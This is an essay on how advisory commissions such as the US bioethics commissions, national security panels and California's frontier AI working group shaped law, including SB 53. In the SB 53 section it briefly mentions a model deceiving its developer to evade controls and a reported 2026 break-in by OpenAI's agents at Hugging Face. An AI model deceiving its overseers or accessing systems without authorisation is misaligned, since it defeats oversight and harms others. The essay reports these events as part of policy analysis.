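When Congress created the National Commission in 1974, it also required the health secretary to answer the commission's recommendations. Section 205 of the National Research Act (*Public Law 93-348*, 1974) gave the secretary 60 days to publish each recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite comments. He then had 180 days to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. If he decided it was not, he had to publish his decision with "an adequate statement of the reasons for his determination". If he agreed, he had to act "as expeditiously as is feasible", with no fixed deadline.

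The commission's report on institutional review boards went through this procedure. These boards, based in hospitals and universities, review studies on human subjects before researchers may begin them. The commission believed that researchers should not judge the ethics of their own studies alone, because their interest in the results can conflict with their subjects' welfare. It preferred local boards to regional or national ones because local members know the conditions in which the research takes place. Its broadest proposal was that any institution taking federal money for health care or health research should submit all its human research to a board, whoever paid for the study.

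The commission's report is dated 1 September 1978. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published it 90 days later, on 30 November, as *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The 180-day deadline for a decision passed in late May 1979. In mid-August, 257 days after publication, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) proposed a rule that adopted the recommendations "for the most part". The FDA had already proposed its own standards for review boards, but withdrew them so that the two agencies could propose matching ones. The agencies held joint hearings in three cities and received hundreds of comments, and from April 1980 officials met weekly to work through the material. The department published the final rule on 26 January 1981, six days after President Reagan took office. The rule took effect on 27 July, almost three years after the date of the commission's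 report.

In *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy* (1981), the department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, explained its decisions on the disputed points topic by topic. It rejected the 1979 draft's broadest proposal, which would have covered studies paid for by others at any institution that received the department's research money. The final rule covered only studies that the department funded. Nearly 100 of the more than 500 commenters addressed this point, and most opposed the wider coverage. Some called it an intrusion on academic freedom. The department's lawyers found no clear authority for it in the 1974 Act. The President's Commission also objected, so one expert commission helped to defeat another's proposal. The final rule exempted most surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour, which the department presented as a major deregulation.

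Section 205 had led to a reasoned answer, but a late one, and the Act set no penalty for lateness. The Act also let officials propose rules without ever finishing them. In 1978 the department proposed rules for research on children and on people institutionalised as mentally disabled, after the commission had reported on both groups. It was still considering them in January 1981. It finished the rules on children in 1983 and never finished the others.

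The duty bound only the secretary. The commission also wanted one set of regulations for the whole federal government, which required a new law or a presidential order, and Congress had set no deadline for itself. The President's Commission returned to the subject in *Protecting Human Subjects* (1981), and the FDA later traced the shared policy back to that report. On 18 June 1991, almost thirteen years after the National Commission's report, fifteen departments and agencies issued the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, now called the Common Rule. The wait probably did limited harm, because the commission had found that nearly every agency with a policy on human subjects already largely followed the health department's standards.

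The secretary's task was easier because review boards already operated at most of the 500 institutions concerned and the department had the power to regulate them. HPU's *History of the IRB*, a university guide to review boards, quotes the research ethicist Robert Levine's judgment that the 1981 revisions changed details and procedures but left the general principles of review alone. Few agencies have comparable powers over AI developers, so an official with a duty to respond would often have to publish an explanation that they lack the authority to act. Legislators would at least learn from it what law is missing.

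### Model legislation

The President's Commission could not use the same route for *Defining Death*, because each US state decides when a person is legally dead. By then, doctors could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had permanently stopped. In 1970 Kansas passed the first law recognising death by brain criteria, and other states followed with different wording. The American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the national conference that drafts uniform state laws had each published its own model law.

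The commission worked with all three organisations on a single text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, and in July 1981 it recommended that every state adopt it. Under the Act, a person is dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. A second sentence leaves the method of diagnosis to accepted medical standards, so doctors can change their tests without asking a legislature to change the law.

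Most states enacted the Act or something close to it, and the others reached a similar result through their own statutes or court decisions. New York's highest court accepted brain death in 1984, in two homicide cases where the defendants argued that doctors had caused the deaths by removing organs or ending life support. New Jersey recognised brain death by statute in 1991 but exempted people whose religious beliefs reject it.

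A legislature can block a model law only in its own state, so no single opponent can defeat it everywhere. In a state that does nothing, the courts continue to apply the older definition of death until a case makes them reconsider. This slow route worked well for the new definition partly because the text was short, cost the states almost nothing and gave doctors the legal certainty they wanted, and because no industry stood to lose money. AI rules, by contrast, generally impose costs on companies that can afford to lobby in every state capital.

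A uniform text is also hard to replace. The conference that drafts uniform laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, began revising this one in 2021 but paused in 2023 because participants could not agree, so the 1981 wording remains in force.

### Reports in court

In March 1983 the President's Commission published *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* while prosecutors in Los Angeles were pursuing two doctors for murder. Their patient, Clarence Herbert, had fallen into a deep coma after surgery. At his family's request, the doctors had disconnected his ventilator and later removed his feeding and hydration tubes. The California Court of Appeal stopped the prosecution that October in *Barber v. Superior Court*. The judges drew on the commission's reasoning when they treated artificial feeding like other medical treatment and asked whether its likely benefits to the patient outweighed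 its burdens.

In 1985 the New Jersey Supreme Court also cited the report, in the case of Claire Conroy, a nursing home resident whose nephew wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube. Conroy died with the tube in place while the case was still in court, but the judges ruled anyway to guide later decisions. They followed only some of the commission's advice. The commission had wanted families and doctors to make most of these decisions without going to court or to officials, but the judges required a state ombudsman to investigate before anyone withdrew feeding from a nursing home resident like Conroy.

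Judges are useful to a commission because, unlike legislators, they cannot easily put off a question once a case is in front of them. They can also adopt an argument without needing a legislative majority or budget funding. But a higher court can reverse them, a legislature can override them by statute, and their decisions bind only their own jurisdiction. If nobody sues, the report has no legal effect by this route.

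Courts could use an AI panel's work in the same way. In a lawsuit over damage done by an AI system, a panel's account of sound testing might help a judge or jury decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The ruling would come only after someone had been harmed, and it might concern a model the developer had since withdrawn.

### Advice that takes effect unless someone blocks it

Congress has sometimes let experts' proposals take effect unless it blocks them. One example is the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges consult when sentencing offenders. At least four of its seven voting members must approve an amendment. The commission sends its amendments to Congress by 1 May, and they normally take effect on 1 November unless Congress passes a law to stop them. The commission is a permanent agency within the judicial branch, so it has more power than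 an advisory commission, but Congress could use the same procedure for an advisory commission.

In 1995 the U.S. Sentencing Commission voted four to three to treat crack and powder cocaine equally in the federal sentencing guidelines, which then counted a gram of crack as 100 grams of powder. Congress passed a law rejecting the change, and President Clinton signed it on 30 October, two days before the amendment would have taken effect. In 2007 the commission proposed a smaller reduction in crack sentences, which took effect because Congress did not reject it.

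The procedure works only when the commission has enough members to vote. The Sentencing Commission had too few from 2019 to 2022, so it could not amend the guidelines. A president can stop such a body by making no nominations, and the Senate can do the same by confirming no one. The guidelines have also been weaker since 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider them but need not follow them.

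Military base closures were a harder political problem. Nearly every member of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases but would fight to keep the one at home. In 1977 Congress required lengthy studies and advance notice before any large closure, and for the next decade the Pentagon closed no major base. Congress tried a commission in 1988, then passed a law in 1990 that governed four further rounds of closures, in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

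Under the 1990 law, the defence secretary published selection criteria, then a list of bases to close or shrink. An independent commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, visited bases and held hearings. It could change the list only where it found that the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria. The president then accepted or rejected the whole list and could return it to the commission once. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress, which could not remove individual bases, passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

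This all-or-nothing vote let a legislator oppose a local closure in public without stopping the others. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list, and Congress blocked none of the rounds it had authorised. But it kept control over whether to authorise a new round. From 2012 the Pentagon repeatedly asked for one, and Congress refused.

Legislators cannot easily block such proposals. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can override an executive decision of this kind only by passing a law, which the president may veto. In practice, blocking a package that the president supports takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A legislature is therefore unlikely to give experts this much power unless the subject is narrow and it has settled the criteria beforehand. Updates to a technical limit would meet those conditions better than a new system of AI licensing.

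### Draft bills handed to legislators

To help get its recommendations into law, the National Security Commission on AI wrote proposals as bill text, which saved congressional staff the work of drafting them. During 2020 it also released recommendations in instalments, in time for the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for six decades. The leaders of six congressional committees had appointed twelve of the commission's fifteen members, so many of the people who would receive its proposals had helped to choose its members.

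Congress enacted the first group of proposals on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission submitted its final report. The defence act moved the Pentagon's AI centre under the deputy defence secretary and allowed for a high-level steering committee on emerging technology. It also set up a task force to plan a shared computing resource for AI researchers. The next year Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, as the commission had urged, although a chip shortage and the industry's lobbying contributed heavily to the decision.

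Congress did not enact several of the commission's more ambitious proposals, including a White House council on technology competition under the vice president, an academy to train digital specialists for government, and $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026. The share of its proposals that became law is much higher if partial steps count, such as the task force Congress created to plan the national computing resource the commission had asked for.

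The committee leaders who negotiate the annual defence act can drop a proposal without a public vote or an explanation. The sponsor can try again at a known date the next year, but has to start over, and the proposal has no legal effect in the meantime. The act also favours proposals connected with defence. A plan to regulate commercial AI developers would have to go through many more committees and would face more opposition.

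### California: from a veto to a law

California's case began with SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of its successor, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have updated the rules, and a company whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

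Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to basic uses of large models. He wanted a solution based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

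Newsom asked three people to prepare a report: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. No statute created the group or required anyone to respond to it. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 that summer, so the governor's choice was deliberate, though the outside reviewers included supporters of stricter rules such as Yoshua Bengio.

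The group released a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. Some commenters thought the draft's comparison with tobacco and oil companies was unfair, because AI developers already publish safety reports. Others disagreed about whether computing power was a sensible basis for regulation. In the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) kept the historical cases but said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They added that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the three months since the draft.

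The final report came out on 17 June, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, as Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* noted. The ban could have made the group's work pointless, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it two weeks later. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They recommended "trust but verify", in which developers disclose what they know and outsiders check it. They based their argument on the example of the tobacco industry, which publicly cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful even though its own research had confirmed the harm.

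Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and later amendments incorporated recommendations from the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the recommendations with the enacted text, which is reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 did |
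|---|---|
| Publish how developers assess and reduce severe risks | Took it, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Publish the results of testing before release | Took it, as summaries from the same large developers |
| Publish how developers protect model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work | Took it, for the same large developers |
| Disclose how developers obtain training data and how people use the models | Left it out, though an earlier state law covers some training data |
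| Have independent evaluators check safety claims | Dropped audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030 |
| Protect outside researchers who test models from legal threats | Left it out |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers as well as illegal acts | Took it for employees who handle safety risks, but removed contractors |
| Require developers to report incidents and let users do so | Took it, with a narrow definition of an incident |
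| Avoid thresholds based on general measures of company size | Used annual revenue, alongside a compute threshold |
| Build in a way to update thresholds | Left the decision with legislators, whom a state department advises each year |

The law kept much of the trust in the report's "trust but verify" approach but dropped most of the verification. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. The report had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into the law's opening findings but left out third-party evaluations.

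Most of the cuts came late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Besides dropping the audits, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and raised the revenue threshold for large developers, which had been $100 million. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. An earlier version would have made these assessments public.

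The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other technology associations opposed it unless legislators changed it further. They argued that separate whistleblower rules for one industry risked confusion and inconsistency, and they objected to an inflexible 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and to fines for what might be paperwork errors. They also objected to the bill's revenue threshold, quoting a warning in the report by Bommasani and colleagues that a rule based on company size might miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

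Anthropic, which supported the bill, also quoted the report and praised SB 53 for applying "trust but verify" through disclosure instead of technical mandates. Members can more easily agree on a report that takes no side on a bill, and both sides could cite this one. But its neutrality also let legislators drop the independent audits and still describe the bill as carrying out the report.

The narrow definition of an incident may be the most important cut. Loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed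 to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in 2026 might not have to be reported, because it injured nobody.

A committee could have held the bill, either chamber could have voted it down, and Newsom could have vetoed it as he had Wiener's earlier bill. If nobody had acted, the report would have remained a set of principles. The bill was less likely to fail because Wiener had it ready when the report appeared, and because the governor would have found it awkward to reject a much milder bill based on advice he had requested. The annual legislative calendar also gave everyone a deadline in September. These advantages had little to do with the quality of the report, and a commission cannot always arrange them.

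Other states can copy California's law, much as they copied the definition of death, though no uniform law body has drafted a text for them. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that cut the fines and brought the bill closer to California's law.

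## How much influence past commissions had

California's law is a single case, and admirers and critics of commissions can both find cases that support their view. A few researchers have tried to measure influence across many reports. Gray's 1993 comparison of the National Commission and the President's Commission is still the most detailed. Each commission produced ten reports, not counting a summary volume, so he could ask why some reports from the same commission had influence and others didn't.

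### Twenty reports by two commissions

Gray searched databases of court cases, the Federal Register, medical journals and law reviews for citations to each report. He also surveyed former members and staff, asking which reports had had a critical impact on public policy, which had influenced bioethics, and which were going unused. He received 12 replies from the National Commission and 14 from the President's Commission.

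Based on their answers, he classed four of the National Commission's reports as successes (the *Belmont Report* and those on fetuses, children and institutional review boards), three as mixed and three as failures. The President's Commission had one clear success, *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, five partial successes and four reports that had mostly gone unused.

Citations were just as uneven. Courts and the Federal Register cited the President's Commission's reports 108 times. Of these citations, 41 were to *Deciding to Forego*, including three in Supreme Court cases, and 37 were to *Protecting Human Subjects*. The table shows the citation counts for six of the ten reports beside the survey answers.

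| Report | Court cases | Federal Register | Law reviews | Respondents who saw a critical policy impact | Respondents who said it was gathering dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | 36 | 5 | 71 | 12 | 0 |
| *Defining Death* | 7 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| *Making Health Care Decisions* | 7 | 3 | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| *Splicing Life* | 0 | 11 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* | 0 | 37 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
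| *Compensating for Research Injuries* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The two measures often give different results. *Protecting Human Subjects* was the most cited report in the Federal Register, yet more respondents thought it was going unused than thought it had changed policy. All those citations came from one recommendation, which led to the Common Rule. Gray warns that one regulatory action can appear in the Federal Register many times, and that an agency can cite a report without ever finishing a rule. *Defining Death* was one of the most influential reports, but a citation count makes it look minor because its main effect was on state statutes, which Gray's databases did not cover.

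The counts are even less reliable for the National Commission, because the legal database began in 1981, three years after the commission's last report, and so misses most of the regulations that followed from its work. Courts cited the commission most often for a letter, rather than a report, about consent forms for the swine flu vaccine. In 1976 Congress had required the Centers for Disease Control to consult the commission about the forms, and people who said the vaccine had injured them later brought up the consultation in their lawsuits.

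### Why some reports failed

The National Commission's three failed reports covered public access to research proposals, the ethics of the health department's own medical services, and future advances in biomedicine. None of these topics was close to the commission's main subject, research on human beings, and no member had been chosen with them in mind. Gray concludes that a topic needs an influential member or staffer who insists that the commission take it seriously. Members ran the National Commission, so a subject that bored them got a perfunctory report. The President's Commission had a staff director who assigned people to every topic, which may be why none of its reports failed completely.

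*Deciding to Forego* had champions from the start because it grew out of questions the commission had encountered while working on *Defining Death*. Twelve of the 14 respondents also named outside interest in the subject as a major help. *Defining Death* had some luck with its timing. It came out on the day members of Congress introduced a constitutional amendment defining the beginning of human life, and the executive director and a commissioner appeared on the television programme *Nightline* that evening.

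*Compensating for Research Injuries* had little influence, although respondents praised its thoroughness. Only the health department could act on it, and nobody outside the commission was pressing the department to act. Researchers opposed compensation, and the commission had found few injuries. Some staff also blamed the lack of a requirement that the department respond. Such a requirement had applied to the National Commission's recommendations.

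*Making Health Care Decisions* called on doctors and patients to share decisions and backed this with survey data, but no agency could order doctors to do it. One respondent said that doctors did not take informed consent seriously and that "no amount of writing, however good, makes any difference".

These verdicts come from people judging their own work. Gray concedes that his methods were unlikely to draw out the harshest views. He had also served on the National Commission's staff and consulted for the President's Commission. The bias can also be unfavorable, since many former staff of the President's Commission were academics who judged reports by their scholarship, and some were still angry about old arguments. The National Commission's staff were mostly career officials. One group counted four successes and the other only one, but this may reflect differences between the staffs more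 than differences between the commissions.

A commission's influence can also be unwelcome. Half of the National Commission's respondents thought its report on prisoners had critically affected policy, mostly by ending research in prisons, but they disagreed about whether that was good.

### The report that tried to look ahead

The failed report on future advances, known as the Special Study, was meant to do the job that governments mostly want an AI panel to do. Senator Walter Mondale proposed it to find out what new developments in biomedical and behavioural research would mean for society, and Congress added it to the National Commission's other duties.

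The commission gave most of the work to a contractor, who ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The staff director and several members were sceptical of the method, and the contractor had little contact with the commission. The commission's own report filled only the first ten pages of a thick volume, and the rest was appendices. Gray found no citations to the report in any of his databases. Eight of the 12 respondents said it was gathering dust, and none thought it had influenced policy or bioethics.

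This is poor evidence that forecasting cannot work, because the study also had most of the other problems that made reports fail. It had no champion, no agency was waiting for its advice, and some respondents said the commission had been short of time.

The Institute of Medicine committee that requested Gray's paper had broader doubts about predicting ethical problems. Its sponsors had asked how the country could anticipate those arising from new biomedical technology, but the committee explained in the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* that it had dropped this goal as impractical, since nobody could have predicted most of the dilemmas that earlier innovations had created. It settled for "early recognition" of problems and permanent arrangements for dealing with them promptly.

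Two reports by the President's Commission suggest that this was too gloomy. *Splicing Life* discussed human gene therapy years before the first approved trial, and it helped persuade NIH to set up a subcommittee to review such trials. The commission's 1983 report on genetic screening attracted new readers about ten years later, when tests for cystic fibrosis became available. Both reports considered what people would do next with techniques that scientists already had, which is much easier than predicting discoveries. An AI panel could do the same with abilities that appear in a laboratory's newest model. But it would have only months before those abilities spread, so its report would need readers much sooner.

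### Tracking 120 recommendations

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which produced the 1997 cloning report, sent the White House six reports containing 120 recommendations. RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), by Elisa Eiseman, tracked how the president, Congress, government agencies, professional societies, foundations, other countries and international organisations responded to each report. It found that none of the recommendations had led to legislation, but that NIH and other agencies responsible for much of the federally funded research on human participants had adopted several and issued guidelines based on them.

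Tracking each recommendation is more informative than counting citations because it shows whether anyone acted on it. But the study came out only two years after the commission closed, and the Common Rule took ten years to follow from the report behind it. A simple tally also gives a ban on cloning children the same weight as a change to a consent form.

Judgments of a commission's influence depend on the yardstick as much as the data. Arthur Caplan, writing in Issues in Science and Technology the same year, asked what value the commission and its successor could have had if the disputes they studied were still unresolved. By that standard, a commission that changed how NIH reviews research can look useless, though Eiseman's readers may find it useful.

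### National security commissions

There have been too few bioethics commissions for much statistical work, but there have been more on national security. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) examined all 51 US national security commissions that reported from 1981 through 2006. It left out the military base commissions because their proposals had legal force.

To measure influence, Tama checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median commission scored 2.95. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

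In Tama's statistical tests, which controlled for other differences between the panels, those formed after a disaster or scandal had more influence than those formed in calm times to promote a policy. Panels also had more influence if they had a narrow mandate rather than a broad one, or were created by the executive branch rather than Congress. Tama notes that commissions appointed to deflect pressure therefore tend to produce more reform than commissions appointed to change policy. He attributes the panels' influence mainly to the political credibility they gain when members of both parties agree, and much less to technical expertise. He adds in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011) that more than two-thirds of the panels issued unanimous reports.

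Congress takes longer to form a panel, and its panels often have more members, as Glenn Hastedt notes in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012). Size may therefore partly explain the weaker record of congressional panels, along with delay and partisanship. The number of recommendations seems to matter less. Tama replies to the reviewers that his data give no clear evidence that shorter lists do better, although journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of proposals.

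Another reviewer, Loch Johnson, doubted the ratings. Some commissions' scores rested on as few as two interviews, and the median was six. A commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. A 1996 commission on the intelligence agencies scored 2.78, although Johnson believes it led to many quiet improvements inside them. Johnson had worked for the 1996 commission, so he is not neutral, but a gap of 0.3 between averages of a few opinions is too small to rank the two. The scores are more useful for distinguishing the highest-rated commissions from the lowest.

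The researcher Amy Zegart found that agencies carried out very little of what intelligence commissions proposed in the decade before September 2001. Tama attributes their disagreement partly to her stricter test, which counts a reform only if it was put into practice, not just adopted. The attacks also put pressure on the government that it had not faced in the 1990s. Zegart's test is closer to what matters for a durable rule. Congress created a director of national intelligence, as the 11 September commission had urged, but gave the post weaker powers over budgets and staff than the commission wanted.

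The two-year limit also means that the timing of outside events can decide whether a commission counts as a success. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years, and proposed a homeland security agency. The press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the idea. Congress created the department in November 2002, within the limit, but the report would have counted as a failure if the attacks had come three years later.

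The finding about crises is discouraging for AI panels, because governments have set up most of them without a crisis. The National Security Commission on AI had every disadvantage Tama lists, since Congress created it in calm times and gave it a broad mandate. Yet Congress enacted some of its proposals within months. The 11 September commission was also a congressional panel with a broad mandate, and it got the highest score of all. These factors affect a commission's chances of influence, but its own conduct can outweigh them. Tama expects similar patterns outside national security but did not test for them. Rules that impose costs on an industry may well meet more resistance than a reorganisation of government agencies.

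Older work gives a rougher picture. Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study of 99 commissions, which Tama summarises, found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. That is an easy test, since one such recommendation was enough to pass it. Tutchings, who studied more than 100 commissions, reports that their contribution to policy fell sharply as their membership became more varied. Commissions were also taking on more divisive subjects in the 1960s, so the change in membership may not be the cause. The 1968 report of Governor Otto Kerner's commission on urban riots sold more than two million copies but brought about no significant change in policy.

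### What would have happened anyway

None of these studies could observe the same government facing the same problem without a commission. This matters most for the finding about crises, because a disaster makes politicians want reform and also makes them appoint panels, so reform might follow even if the panel did nothing. Governments also choose when to appoint commissions. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile between 1990 and 2022, argues that governments use commissions to escape blame but avoid them when giving experts authority looks too risky. If so, the commissions available to study are disproportionately those whose advice governments expected to tolerate.

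Commissions also tend to recommend what others have already proposed. Reformers had been suggesting a director of national intelligence since at least 1971, and several states recognised brain death before *Defining Death* appeared. Former staff credited that report with speeding up uniform state laws, which is more believable than the claim that it caused states to accept brain death.

Advocates are sometimes less cautious about the influence of past commissions. A working group convened by the National Academies cited RAND's study and the 1995 volume containing Gray's chapter as documenting their impact. The volume's committee was more careful, observing that gross abuse of research subjects seemed to have declined after the National Commission's reports, "whether or not due to" them.

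The most convincing evidence comes from officials who opposed a change and then had to make it. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, mainly to defuse criticism over the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The commission proposed combining the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into one service. The bureau's director objected, but Bush overruled him. An FBI official who had opposed the change told Tama that it happened because the commission's report led Bush to insist on it. Such officials have little reason to exaggerate the commission's importance, but they could not know whether Bush, under the same pressure, would have adopted a similar plan from someone else.

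## Which kinds of rule last

How quickly a recommendation may go out of date after becoming law depends partly on the kind of rule. A principle, such as those in the *Belmont Report*, is a general standard that others must apply to cases. A numerical limit sets a fixed threshold, such as the 14 days the Warnock Committee allowed for growing embryos in research. A procedure, such as the one in the National Commission's report on institutional review boards, specifies who must review or approve something and leaves the decision to them.

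### The Belmont principles

The *Belmont Report* contains three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means maximizing the likely benefits of research and minimizing the likely harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, so that researchers do not choose subjects merely because they are poor, confined or easy to reach. The commission paired each principle with a practice: informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the fair selection of subjects.

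Federal rules turned those practices into criteria for review boards. If a hospital wanted to test a sedative on people with dementia, the board would ask who can consent for the patients, whether a less risky study could answer the same question, and why the researchers chose nursing home residents over people living at home. These questions come from the principles, but the board members have to answer them. Brian and Cook‐Deegan trace the two halves of this system, independent review and informed consent, to the National Commission's reports, and both are still in place.

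The principles have lasted partly because people can find new meanings in them. In 1978 justice mainly meant protecting poor and institutionalised people from researchers who used them because they were convenient. In the late 1980s people with AIDS demanded places in drug trials, and women's health advocates objected that researchers had tested many drugs mostly on men. Both groups appealed to justice, and in 1993 Congress required NIH to include women and minorities in the clinical research it funds. Policy had moved, under the same principle, from keeping vulnerable groups out of trials towards including them.

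Officials began revising the Common Rule, the federal policy based on the commission's work, in 2011 and published the new text in January 2017. It took effect in 2018. Consent forms must now open with a short summary of the facts most likely to matter to someone deciding whether to join. Boards no longer have to re-examine most low-risk studies every year, and a study that runs at several American institutions generally needs approval from only one board. Oral history and journalism fall outside the definition of research.

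The officials dropped their most disputed idea, to require consent for research on leftover blood and tissue even after a laboratory had removed the patients' names. Supporters thought respect for persons demanded it, while opponents thought it would obstruct valuable research that carried almost no risk. The Belmont principles could support either side. Officials left all three principles unchanged, and under the revised rule, agency heads must follow them when deciding whether the policy covers an activity.

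The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert criticized this kind of reasoning in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), describing people who recited beneficence, autonomy and justice as a "mantra". They argued that such principles list things to consider without explaining how they fit together or which one prevails in a conflict. Two people can therefore cite the same list, reach opposite conclusions and each believe that a theory supports them. Their main target was a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, but Beauchamp had also helped draft the *Belmont Report*.

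The dispute over leftover tissue supports them. The commission itself had conceded that its principles could not always settle particular problems beyond dispute. The principles still give a board whose members come from different professions a useful shared list of questions. But they would probably have had little effect without regulations that gave boards the job of applying them and the power to refuse a study.

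### The 14-day limit

The Warnock Committee wanted a limit that nobody could reinterpret. Its members accepted that an embryo develops continuously and that no single moment matters more than all the others, but they thought Parliament needed a precise line "in order to allay public anxiety". Witnesses had suggested several limits, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form.

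The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a thickened line of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body will form. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some members doubted that it was yet an individual. The British Act of 1990 bans keeping an embryo in the laboratory once the streak has appeared or 14 days after egg and sperm are mixed, whichever comes first. Time in a freezer does not count. Mary Warnock later said that one attraction of the number was that everybody can count to 14.

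At least a dozen countries wrote the same limit into law, and scientific bodies in others adopted it as a guideline. It gave people who wanted the research a legal basis for it and people who feared the research a barrier. For three decades the limit did not restrict researchers in practice, because they could not keep human embryos alive much longer than a week, when an embryo would normally implant in the womb. Scientists' willingness to respect it therefore went untested.

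In May 2016 two teams, one led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and the other by Ali Brivanlou in New York, reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped because of the 14-day limit. The Cambridge team would have broken the law by exceeding it, but the New York team faced only a professional guideline. By 2019 Chinese scientists had kept monkey embryos alive to day 20, which suggested that human embryos could also be grown for longer.

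The International Society for Stem Cell Research had prohibited growing human embryos beyond 14 days. In its 2021 guidelines, it removed the prohibition but did not approve the practice or propose a new limit. It asked national academies, funders and regulators to hold public discussions first, and said a specialised review could consider individual projects where the law and public opinion allowed them.

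In late 2024, Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses embryo research, backed extending the limit on growing embryos in the lab from 14 days to 28. Researchers want to study the third and fourth weeks because many miscarriages and birth defects begin then. After about 28 days, they can learn more from tissue donated after abortions. Only Parliament can change the limit, which is set by law, and a year later the government had not introduced a bill to do so. Some supporters of embryo research have been wary of asking for a change, since the debate could also end in a tighter law.

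The limit lasted until 2016 because nobody could reach it. It has held since then, even though some scientists could have gone past it and had good reasons to want to. The primitive streak appears at the same age as it did in 1984, so the committee's reason is as strong or as weak as it ever was. Obeying the limit required no sacrifice then, but now it means giving up knowledge that might help patients. People have still stopped at the limit, but that doesn't settle whether 14 days is the best number today.

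The 14-day limit fails when researchers can do their work without what the law defines as an embryo. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used stem cells, with no egg or sperm, to grow structures that resembled a 14-day embryo. Because there was no fertilisation, there is no first day to count from. British scientists responded in 2024 with a voluntary code that sets no general limit in days. Instead, a committee agrees an end point for each project.

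### Review boards

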